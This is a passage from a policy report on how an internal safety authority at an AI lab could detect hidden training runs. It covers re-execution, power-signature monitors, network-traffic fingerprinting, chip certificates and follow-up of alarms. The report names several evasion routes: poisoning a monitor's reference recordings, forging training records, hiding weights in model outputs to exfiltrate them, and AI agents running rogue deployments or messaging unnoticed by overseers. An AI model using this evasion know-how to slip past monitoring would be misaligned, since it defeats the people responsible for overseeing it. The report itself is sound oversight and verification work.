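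As with chip inspections, the authority has to draw its sample after the operator can no longer change the record. Otherwise, the operator could make sure that the chosen stretches were genuine. Suppose a run of 147,000 chip-hours, the size of DeepSeek-R1's, is divided into 1,000 stretches, and the operator invented 100 of them. If the authority repeats 30 stretches, the same sampling formula gives a 96% chance that at least one of them is invented. Repeating them takes about 4,400 chip-hours, or 3% of the original run.

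An evaluation is easier to repeat, because the authority only needs to ask the same model some of the same questions and compare the answers. But matching answers don't show that the job did nothing else. The engineer behind "eval-tone" could have run a real evaluation for 100 chip-hours and used the remaining 2,972 for training. The authority should therefore also time its own run. If the full set of questions would take 100 chip-hours, the evaluation accounts for about 3% of the job's total.

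#### What random variation does to the comparison

Two correctly labeled runs of the same training code seldom end with exactly the same weights. Computers round the results of floating-point additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add their numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting small differences carry over from one training step to the next.

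The authority therefore needs a tolerance. It can run one stretch several times, see how far the results spread, and question only a checkpoint that lies well outside that spread. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the chips' random variation was small compared with the signs of a false record. An authority inside the lab can use the same type of chip as the original job, which avoids another source of variation. But repeating the work on fewer chips than the original job used changes the order of the additions, so the tolerance may have to be wider.

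For serving, the operator may be able to remove the variation altogether. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a checker can reproduce a model's output exactly if the operator records five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the chips divided the work
- the software versions
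- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the number of requests changes while the model is serving, and recording it takes a single whole number per step.

#### What a false record would cost

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two tests. A record is faithful if running the declared work gives the declared results. It is unique if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful record without doing the work. Repeating random stretches of the work tests only whether the record is faithful.

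Someone could forge a record that passes that test. One method is to join stretches of different runs and present them as one run. Every stretch except the join is genuine, so 30 random checks of a record with 1,000 stretches would find the join only 3% of the time. It works better to check every stretch with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. A forger could also choose the starting weights, or the order of the training examples, so that training ends at the weights they want. To prevent this, the authority can require that both come from random numbers the operator can't choose.

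These defences suit pre-training better than the small runs that worry a lab most. A fine-tune starts from existing weights, so nobody can pick its starting point at random. In reinforcement learning the model generates its examples as it learns, so there is no fixed list to shuffle. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, so the authority can still check that each checkpoint shows this for the examples listed just before it.

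A forger can also cheat in the code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that only copies prepared weights from the data file at each step. Re-running it would reproduce the recorded result exactly. Someone who read the code would see the copying, so re-execution works only if someone also reads the code.

Nobody knows how little computation a forgery could take, because the defences are rules of thumb that researchers have tested in only a few experiments. But forging a record helps only if it takes less computation than the work it replaces. An operator that forges the record of a 147,000 chip-hour run using 100,000 chip-hours has 47,000 left for something else. A careful chip-hour balance therefore strengthens re-execution by limiting the computation available for forgery.

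An internal authority can catch a mislabelled script by opening the file, which is quicker than re-execution. It needs re-execution for a sample of the largest jobs and for jobs whose files leave doubt about what ran. The main cost is a small cluster, which the authority's own staff must administer because an operator that controls the test machines could fake a matching result. Sixty-four chips supply about 46,000 chip-hours a month, enough to check ten runs the size of R1's in the way described above, if the models fit on them.

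### Comparing the chip's current with recordings of declared work

Unlike re-execution, a signature check doesn't require the operator to have kept complete records. It needs only recordings of the chip's electrical current. Before monitoring starts, the checker records the current during each kind of declared work, and afterwards it flags anything that looks different from those recordings, so it doesn't need any examples of training.

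Kimpson tested this on one Nvidia H200, using a current probe on the chip's power supply and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared activity was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. He cut the recordings into five-second windows, summarized each with 25 numbers, and ran an isolation forest on them. An isolation forest is a program that repeatedly splits the windows at random points. A window unlike the rest ends up alone after a few splits and gets a high anomaly score.

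The program treats scores above a threshold as suspicious. Kimpson set the threshold using a separate day's recordings of honest answer-writing and idling, so that 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded it. During monitoring, a new window started every second, overlapping earlier ones, and the program raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

Kimpson then hid training in five ways: alternating it with serving, running it beside serving as a second program, varying the timing of its steps, adding padding, and running it under a lower power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of hidden training. On the test day, he scored the monitor on 188 bursts of training that he had inserted into serving work, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor was in alarm during or just after every burst. For 47 bursts,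 an alarm was already on when the training began. For the rest, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent less than half an hour writing answers, too little to show how often a busy serving chip would trigger a false alarm. Statistically, that rate could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, which would be unmanageable. A lab would have to require alarms to last much longer, or act only when several chips in the same job raised one together.

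#### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on a reference set of recordings that define normal work. One part of the set trains the program to recognize normal work, and the other sets the threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some declared work out of each part.

| What the program learned from | What set the threshold | Bursts of training missed | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
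| Prompt-reading, answer-writing, idling | Answer-writing, idling | 0 of 188 | One |
| Answer-writing only | Answer-writing only | Hard to count, because an alarm was already on when 164 of 188 began | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Answer-writing only | Answer-writing, idling | 188 of 188 | None |

The middle row is what Kimpson calls a loud failure. The program scored idling as unusual, so the alarm hardly ever stopped and anyone could see that something was wrong. The last row is a silent failure. Idling still scored as unusual, but it now helped set the threshold and raised it to 0.786, compared with 0.629 for the complete reference in the first row. Training scored below 0.786, so the monitor missed every burst. It also raised no alarm during declared work, just as a working monitor would.

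An operator can cause a silent failure by training while the checker makes the reference recordings. Kimpson added windows of ordinary training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, which cover about 28 minutes. Adding 18 training windows, or 90 seconds, was enough to make the monitor miss all the training that ran beside serving at full speed. This happens because of the 5% rule, which puts the threshold among the scores that training gets once training makes up 5% of the recordings that set it.

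If the recordings used to teach the program include training, it learns to treat training as normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings, the check flagged no part of a fine-tune it had not seen before. Training that ran alongside serving went completely undetected only when training made up 60% of the recordings.

The checker can test for silent failure by running some training on purpose and seeing whether the monitor flags it. One such test would expose the monitor in the last row, which flagged only 0.17% of windows of ordinary training, while the working monitor flagged all of them. The same test would not expose the 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings, because the spoiled monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and failed only on training mixed with serving. The test job therefore has to look as much like declared work as a hidden job would.

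Even with a clean reference, the margin was narrow. The hidden run most like declared work never scored below 0.658, and the threshold was based on so little data that it could plausibly have been 0.641. Kimpson also found that with a short reference from one day's serving, the monitor flagged 29% of serving on other days, so the recordings need to span several days. He used a single small model with 168 million weights. He didn't test LoRA mixed with serving, or an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the monitor.

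#### Where a lab could use a signature check

An alarm shows that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran programs unrelated to AI. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

That makes the check a poor fit for research clusters, where engineers start new kinds of experiment every week and each would need its own reference. It could do well on clusters that the lab reserves for serving, where the list of permitted work is short. Even there, the check can't distinguish between similar training jobs. If a team trained the declared model on undeclared examples, the current would probably look much the same.

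The authority could still use a signature to test one suspicious label, if a probe was recording when the job ran. It would run its own copy of the declared evaluation on the same type of chip and compare the two recordings. With direct access, the authority's staff can choose the reference work, start it themselves and stay until it ends. Cankaya describes a further precaution, filling a machine's memory with random data and then requesting pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that returns the right data quickly has no room left for another model. Doing this just before the reference recording would clear out a hidden training job, but wouldn't stop someone from loading one afterwards.

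### Keeping fingerprints of the network traffic

A hidden run is of little use until its results leave the machines that produced them. Two proposals from 2026, both led by Naci Cankaya, would therefore record everything that crosses the boundary of a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device for the link between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya's system overview describes how two hostile governments could use such records. The procedure has six steps:

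1. **Capture.** A network tap, which is a device that copies traffic as it passes, sits on every cable into and out of the cluster. It calculates a fingerprint for each group of data packets without trying to interpret them.
2. **Commitment.** The tap sends only the fingerprints to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else. Each side notes when the fingerprints arrive.
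3. **Storage.** The inspector keeps the fingerprints. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and a list of what each stretch contained, such as "the answer to request 1,204".
4. **Challenge.** Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The operator has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
5. **Test.** These computers recalculate the fingerprints, rebuild the requests and answers, and run the declared model again to see whether it gives the same output.
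6. **Verdict.** At least three groups of computers do the test separately, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the operator has failed the check. If the model gives a different answer, the label may be false, or the operator may have recorded the wrong settings or had a technical fault. Cankaya leaves the investigation that follows to political negotiation.

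As with chip inspections, the number of challenges needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on total traffic.

#### How results could still get out

Someone could hide a message in normal-looking network traffic, either in packet fields that can hold almost any number or in the timing between packets. The proposed device overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Faked hardware failures could still carry information, but by the paper's estimate only about one kilobit a day on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

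The model's own answers leave a much larger gap. When a test has to tolerate small differences between the original answer and the repeated one, an operator can hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits can be hidden in each token. On 200,000 chips writing 2,000 tokens a second each, that comes to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, or a LoRA file a hundredth of that size in about half an hour. The calculation assumes that the chips run at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer. Making the model's output exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and the paper cites work by DeepSeek suggesting that this is possible in a large commercial service.

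Taps at the edge of the data centre don't detect training or prevent anyone from using a hidden model inside it. Tapping the links between servers would show more, but at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a checker could keep only samples. Cankaya expects a serving group of a few hundred chips to be small enough to enclose, because mostly text crosses its boundary. A training run may need a boundary around the entire cluster.

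Neither proposal has been tested at full scale. Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs testing on real hardware, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya presents the system overview as a working draft and asks specialists to point out mistakes. Both proposals also assume that no radio signal, power line or smuggled drive can carry data past the taps.

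#### What an internal authority could borrow

Most of these measures are meant to keep the operator's secrets from the inspector. An authority that is already allowed to read the lab's code and checkpoints does not need three rival groups of computers in a sealed room. It would learn more from the existing storage log, which links each model to the job that made it.

The part of the proposals worth copying is a tap, owned by the authority, on the link between the cluster and the rest of the lab. The tap would record traffic independently of the operator's software, and the authority could compare that record with the storage log. The full system would make more sense in a joint international lab, where some member states might not be allowed to see the code.

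### Certificates signed by the chip

Probes and taps observe a chip from outside, but in principle the chip itself could report what it ran. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work. The operator attaches a description to each job, stating whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Protected software on the chip checks the description against the code and the data. The chip then signs a certificate with a secret key that never leaves the chip.

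Such a certificate could prove that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular answer came from a particular model. Each chip would also track how many certificates it had issued with a counter that can only go up, so a deleted certificate would leave a gap. If each certificate recorded how long the chip had worked, the authority could add up the hours and check whether they accounted for the whole month. The certificates could then reveal both false labels and unlisted jobs. Baker and colleagues note that developers have already published a limited version as open-source software.

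*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop of security, AI and policy researchers, suggests that chips could report the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques without revealing the company's secrets. It also notes that chips would need protection against well-equipped attackers who can open them up, that the reporting would have to work across many different cluster layouts, and that new features take a long time to reach production.

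The doubts that Baker and colleagues have about the security features in current AI chips extend to the next generation, for several reasons:

- **Past failures.** In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this type.
- **Design.** Security experts prefer a separate part of the chip that does nothing but security. Nvidia's chips use a processor that also has other duties.
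- **Control.** The operator owns the building and the machines, so it has time and privacy to attack them.
- **Repair.** Some flaws are fixed in the silicon and no update can remove them. At $30,000 a chip, replacing a 10,000-chip cluster would cost $300 million.

Even with secure hardware, someone could disguise a model's weights as ordinary output, or connect chips that issue no certificates to chips that do. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could check one another before working together, but they regard recognising disguised weights and data as an open problem.

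A certificate also wouldn't show what a job was for. It could prove that "eval-tone" ran a certain program on a certain file of examples, but the authority would still have to open the file to learn whether the examples taught politeness or hacking. If a team has no control over the cluster's software, the frozen copy of the code already gives almost the same assurance for very little money. Certificates would help most against an operator that controls everything except the chip, but the chips aren't yet reliable in that case. A lab can still ask its suppliers for these features when it orders new hardware, and treat the signatures it gets in the meantime as one more record to compare with the others.

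## What to do when the numbers do not add up

Comparing records always turns up mismatches, even in a lab that hides nothing. Before questioning anyone, the authority therefore needs to estimate how many of the mismatches are likely to come from undeclared training runs.

### How many alarms are false

The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed for a building's power meter raises a false alarm on 1% of five-minute recordings. A day has 288 such recordings, so each meter would produce about three false alarms a day, and ten halls with one meter each would produce about 29. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the harmless windows it examined. If the authority ran the classifier once on each of 1,000 harmless jobs, it would flag about 31.

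What a flag is worth depends on the base rate, which is how common hidden training is to begin with. Nobody has published a figure for any lab. Suppose that one in every 1,000 jobs logged as something other than training is really training. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a flagged job is a real case:

P(hidden training, given a flag) = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

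According to its published rates, the classifier detects 98.9% of hidden training jobs and flags 3.06% of harmless ones. If ten of the 10,000 jobs in a month were hidden training, it would probably flag all ten, along with about 306 harmless jobs, so only about 3% of the flagged jobs would be hidden training. If each flag took half an hour to review, the 316 flags would take one person about a month.

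A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose the authority looks up each flagged job in the storage log to see whether it wrote new weights, and this catches 90% of hidden training runs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless jobs. Nine of the ten real cases remain, along with about six of the 306 false ones, so about 60% of the remaining flags are real.

But two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, a telemetry classifier and a current probe may both mistake the processing of a long prompt for training. If half of the 306 harmless jobs trigger the second check for the same reason they triggered the first, about 156 false flags remain alongside the nine real ones, and only about 5% of the flags are real. Two checks can also miss the same training. The classifier and the probe were both weakest at detecting LoRA mixed with serving, so a clean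 result from both is little better evidence than a clean result from one.

The authority can also make each flag more reliable by focusing on jobs that are more likely to be hidden training. If one in 50 of the jobs that read a sensitive model's weights were hidden training, a single flag on such a job would be right about 40% of the time.

### Following up an unexplained residual

A residual is only a number of chip-hours and, unlike a classifier's flag, doesn't identify a particular job. Suppose the monthly balance for a 10,000-chip cluster leaves 120,000 chip-hours unexplained, slightly more than the suggested limit for a significant run. To find their source, the authority can calculate the utilisation that each declared run implies and check the lowest first. Say it finds a run that occupied 600 chips for four weeks, although a test of the same code suggests that three weeks should have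 been enough. The extra week is about 100,000 chip-hours, and the other 20,000 are scattered over hundreds of small jobs.

Before contacting anyone, the authority should copy the run's logs, scripts and checkpoint list, and stop the storage system from deleting old files. This requires no work from researchers and preserves the evidence in case questions prompt someone to delete or alter it. The authority can then work through five steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The times in the table are rough guesses.

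| Step | Cost to researchers | Evidence that would close the case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the job's owner | Half an hour | A specific explanation that other records confirm |
| Compare a second record | None, if the authority already has it | Step times, repair tickets or power readings that account for the extra week |
| Inspect the checkpoints | An hour or two to help load them | One model that improves at the declared pace, and no sign of a second |
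| Visit the hall | Little for researchers, half a day for a technician | Every server is on the inventory and connected where the records place it |
| Suspend the allocation | The project stops, and 600 chips idle for three days waste 43,200 chip-hours | The authority's own test on those servers reproduces the slow speed |

The owner might reply that a faulty network switch halved the run's speed for two weeks. That would explain the extra week exactly, but the authority still has to confirm it. The training log should show steps taking twice as long during those two weeks, and the network team should have a repair ticket. The rack meters provide a better test, because chips waiting on the network normally draw less power. If power stayed high while the declared run slowed, the chips may have been doing something else.

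Checkpoints are worth inspecting even when the meter readings agree. The authority should search the storage log for other weights that the same servers wrote. If some hours remain unexplained, it should visit the hall without notice and check for unlisted servers and switches.

Suspending the allocation is the most disruptive step. If the run has already finished, suspension does little good, and the authority should instead ask for a lock on the resulting weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that treaties require several parties to approve any enforcement action. A lab could similarly require a senior manager outside the project to approve each suspension, and allow an appeal to the board if that manager refuses.

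When a run could do harm quickly, the authority should pause any suspicious job that reads a sensitive model before asking questions. The two-day fine-tune on 64 chips would finish before an exchange of emails did. It can resume from a checkpoint, so pausing it for a day would lose only 1,536 chip-hours.

Some owners won't answer. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty could make the refusal a violation in its own right. A lab could likewise make it a violation to ignore a deadline or delete files after receiving a question. The rule shouldn't cover files that routine maintenance had already deleted, because the owners didn't cause those gaps.

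If the owner is an AI agent, its answers are very weak evidence, but the other steps still work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside leading companies in early 2026 could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, though METR expected more robust deployments to become plausible within months. But nobody was investigating while OpenAI's agents used their message board unnoticed for months, and a lab that investigates only after a monitor alert has less protection than METR's finding suggests.

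Some residuals will never be explained. The authority should record these as open, carry them into the next month's total and tell the board how large a run they could hide. The 20,000 scattered chip-hours in the example are too few for a significant run under the larger limit, but six such months would add up to 120,000.

### What staff know that meters don't

A meter can show that 600 chips were busy, but the employees involved may know things it can't show, such as that a manager told an engineer to choose a misleading job name or that a team has a cloud account the authority doesn't know about.

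Several groups would come across a large hidden run. Researchers would write the code and prepare the data, an administrator would probably assign the chips, and the storage team might notice terabytes of new checkpoints. Finance staff would see the bill if the chips were rented. Most of these people would see only their own part, which might look ordinary to them.

Baker and colleagues regard reporting programmes and interviews as some of the most readily available checks, because neither needs new technology. They expect that people will be able to get round the technical checks until much more research has been done. Interviews can expose a violation when people's accounts conflict, so the authority should interview them separately and ask about particular dates and machines. This may fail if some of those involved are good at lying.

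If n people know about a run and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does follows the same formula as for chip inspections:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows a run is undeclared has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64% with twenty such people and 14% with three. A lab that compartmentalizes sensitive work may have hundreds of people contributing to a run but only three who know it is undeclared. Interviewing the others can still help, because each can describe their part of the work, and the authority can check whether those parts belong to a declared run.

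Codenames can make undeclared runs harder to spot. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic gave METR the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for unreleased models, and that METR understood the company used different names internally. The authority therefore needs every name a project uses. If it has only one set, it could hear an engineer mention a run and not realise that the run was missing from the lab's list.

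People also have to feel safe talking. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a lab should state in writing that telling the safety authority about a training run never counts as a leak.

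### The nearest existing arrangements

Large companies already have internal auditors, who work somewhat like the safety authority. They check whether the company's controls work, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) considers how this could work at AI developers. One option is a system-level audit, which would test access controls, logging and monitoring under real conditions. A complete list of training runs depends on the same controls. The paper rates system-level audits as moderately costly and disruptive, and easier to staff than audits of the models themselves, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills.

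Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers extend beyond particular models to the company's wider controls. They also warn that rapid releases make audits disruptive and that independence is difficult in founder-led companies. A yearly audit would be too slow, since a hidden run could finish and its records disappear between audits. Of the schedules they discuss, continuous auditing would suit a chip-hour balance best.

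The second arrangement is to embed an outside evaluator in the lab. Anthropic proposed this in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. Anthropic has since given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

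OpenAI's first agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, are much narrower. One has METR look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Because the agreement specifies the run, METR's work can't reveal whether there are others. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from one assessor, Apollo Research, for reasons including security and intellectual property.

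The rules on talking to staff also differ. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but the requirement to involve the company would deter anyone who wanted to report a hidden run that management had ordered.

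None of the published terms specifically promises access to compute records. OpenAI's list of the materials it offers assessors includes monitoring systems, but not scheduler logs, chip inventories or power readings. Anthropic's terms could more easily be read to include compute records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't publish, and says it gives evaluators deep access to its information instead. NDTV doesn't list compute records among the exclusions either.

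METR reviewed figures on training and compute at Anthropic and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October, for a separate study of how fast the company's models were improving, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also learned when three unreleased models had finished training. These dates are close to a list of declared runs, but Anthropic supplied them, and METR was measuring progress, not checking whether the list was complete. Outsiders can't reconstruct the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

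The third arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to ITPro, OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. A lab that balanced its chip-hours could offer the balance to an auditor as one of those controls, though OpenAI's description doesn't call for this.

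### The burden on research and the concentration of secrets

An authority that can see every job may slow research and collect the lab's secrets in one place. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that verifying treaties could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

The worry about secrets is well founded, because a competitor who saw a database of every run, with its size, dates and parent model, would learn what the lab thinks is worth trying. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. An internal authority's staff can also change jobs, and someone could steal one of their logins.

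The authority could limit what a thief would learn from its database by collecting fewer fields. To match jobs with declarations, it needs only the job number, owner, chips, servers, times, declaration number and a fingerprint of the parent model. It can open the code, training data and test results only for flagged jobs and a random sample. Someone who stole this smaller database would still learn the size and timing of every run, and the authority would have fewer chances to notice a false label.

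Delayed access reduces the risk further. The lab could immediately send a fingerprint of each full record, which would expose any later edits, and send the record itself a month later, when it would be less useful to a competitor. This wouldn't work for jobs that read sensitive weights, because someone could finish and copy a dangerous fine-tune within the month.

Automatic matching addresses most of the concern that researchers would have too much to review. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time just keeping up. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered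 significantly worse than their own. Comparing job numbers and chip-hours takes no judgment, so ordinary software can do it for all 10,000 jobs. In the earlier example, that would leave about 15 jobs a month for people to look at. At half an hour each, the first question would take researchers less than eight hours a month across the whole lab.

The matching rules would then need to be kept secret too. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst against evaders who had a copy of an earlier version, so the authority should keep its rules and thresholds on machines that neither the operator nor its AI agents can read. The board's auditors should also review a log of the authority's own searches. Without one, a staff member could look up a rival team's runs, out of curiosity or for a future employer, without leaving a trace.
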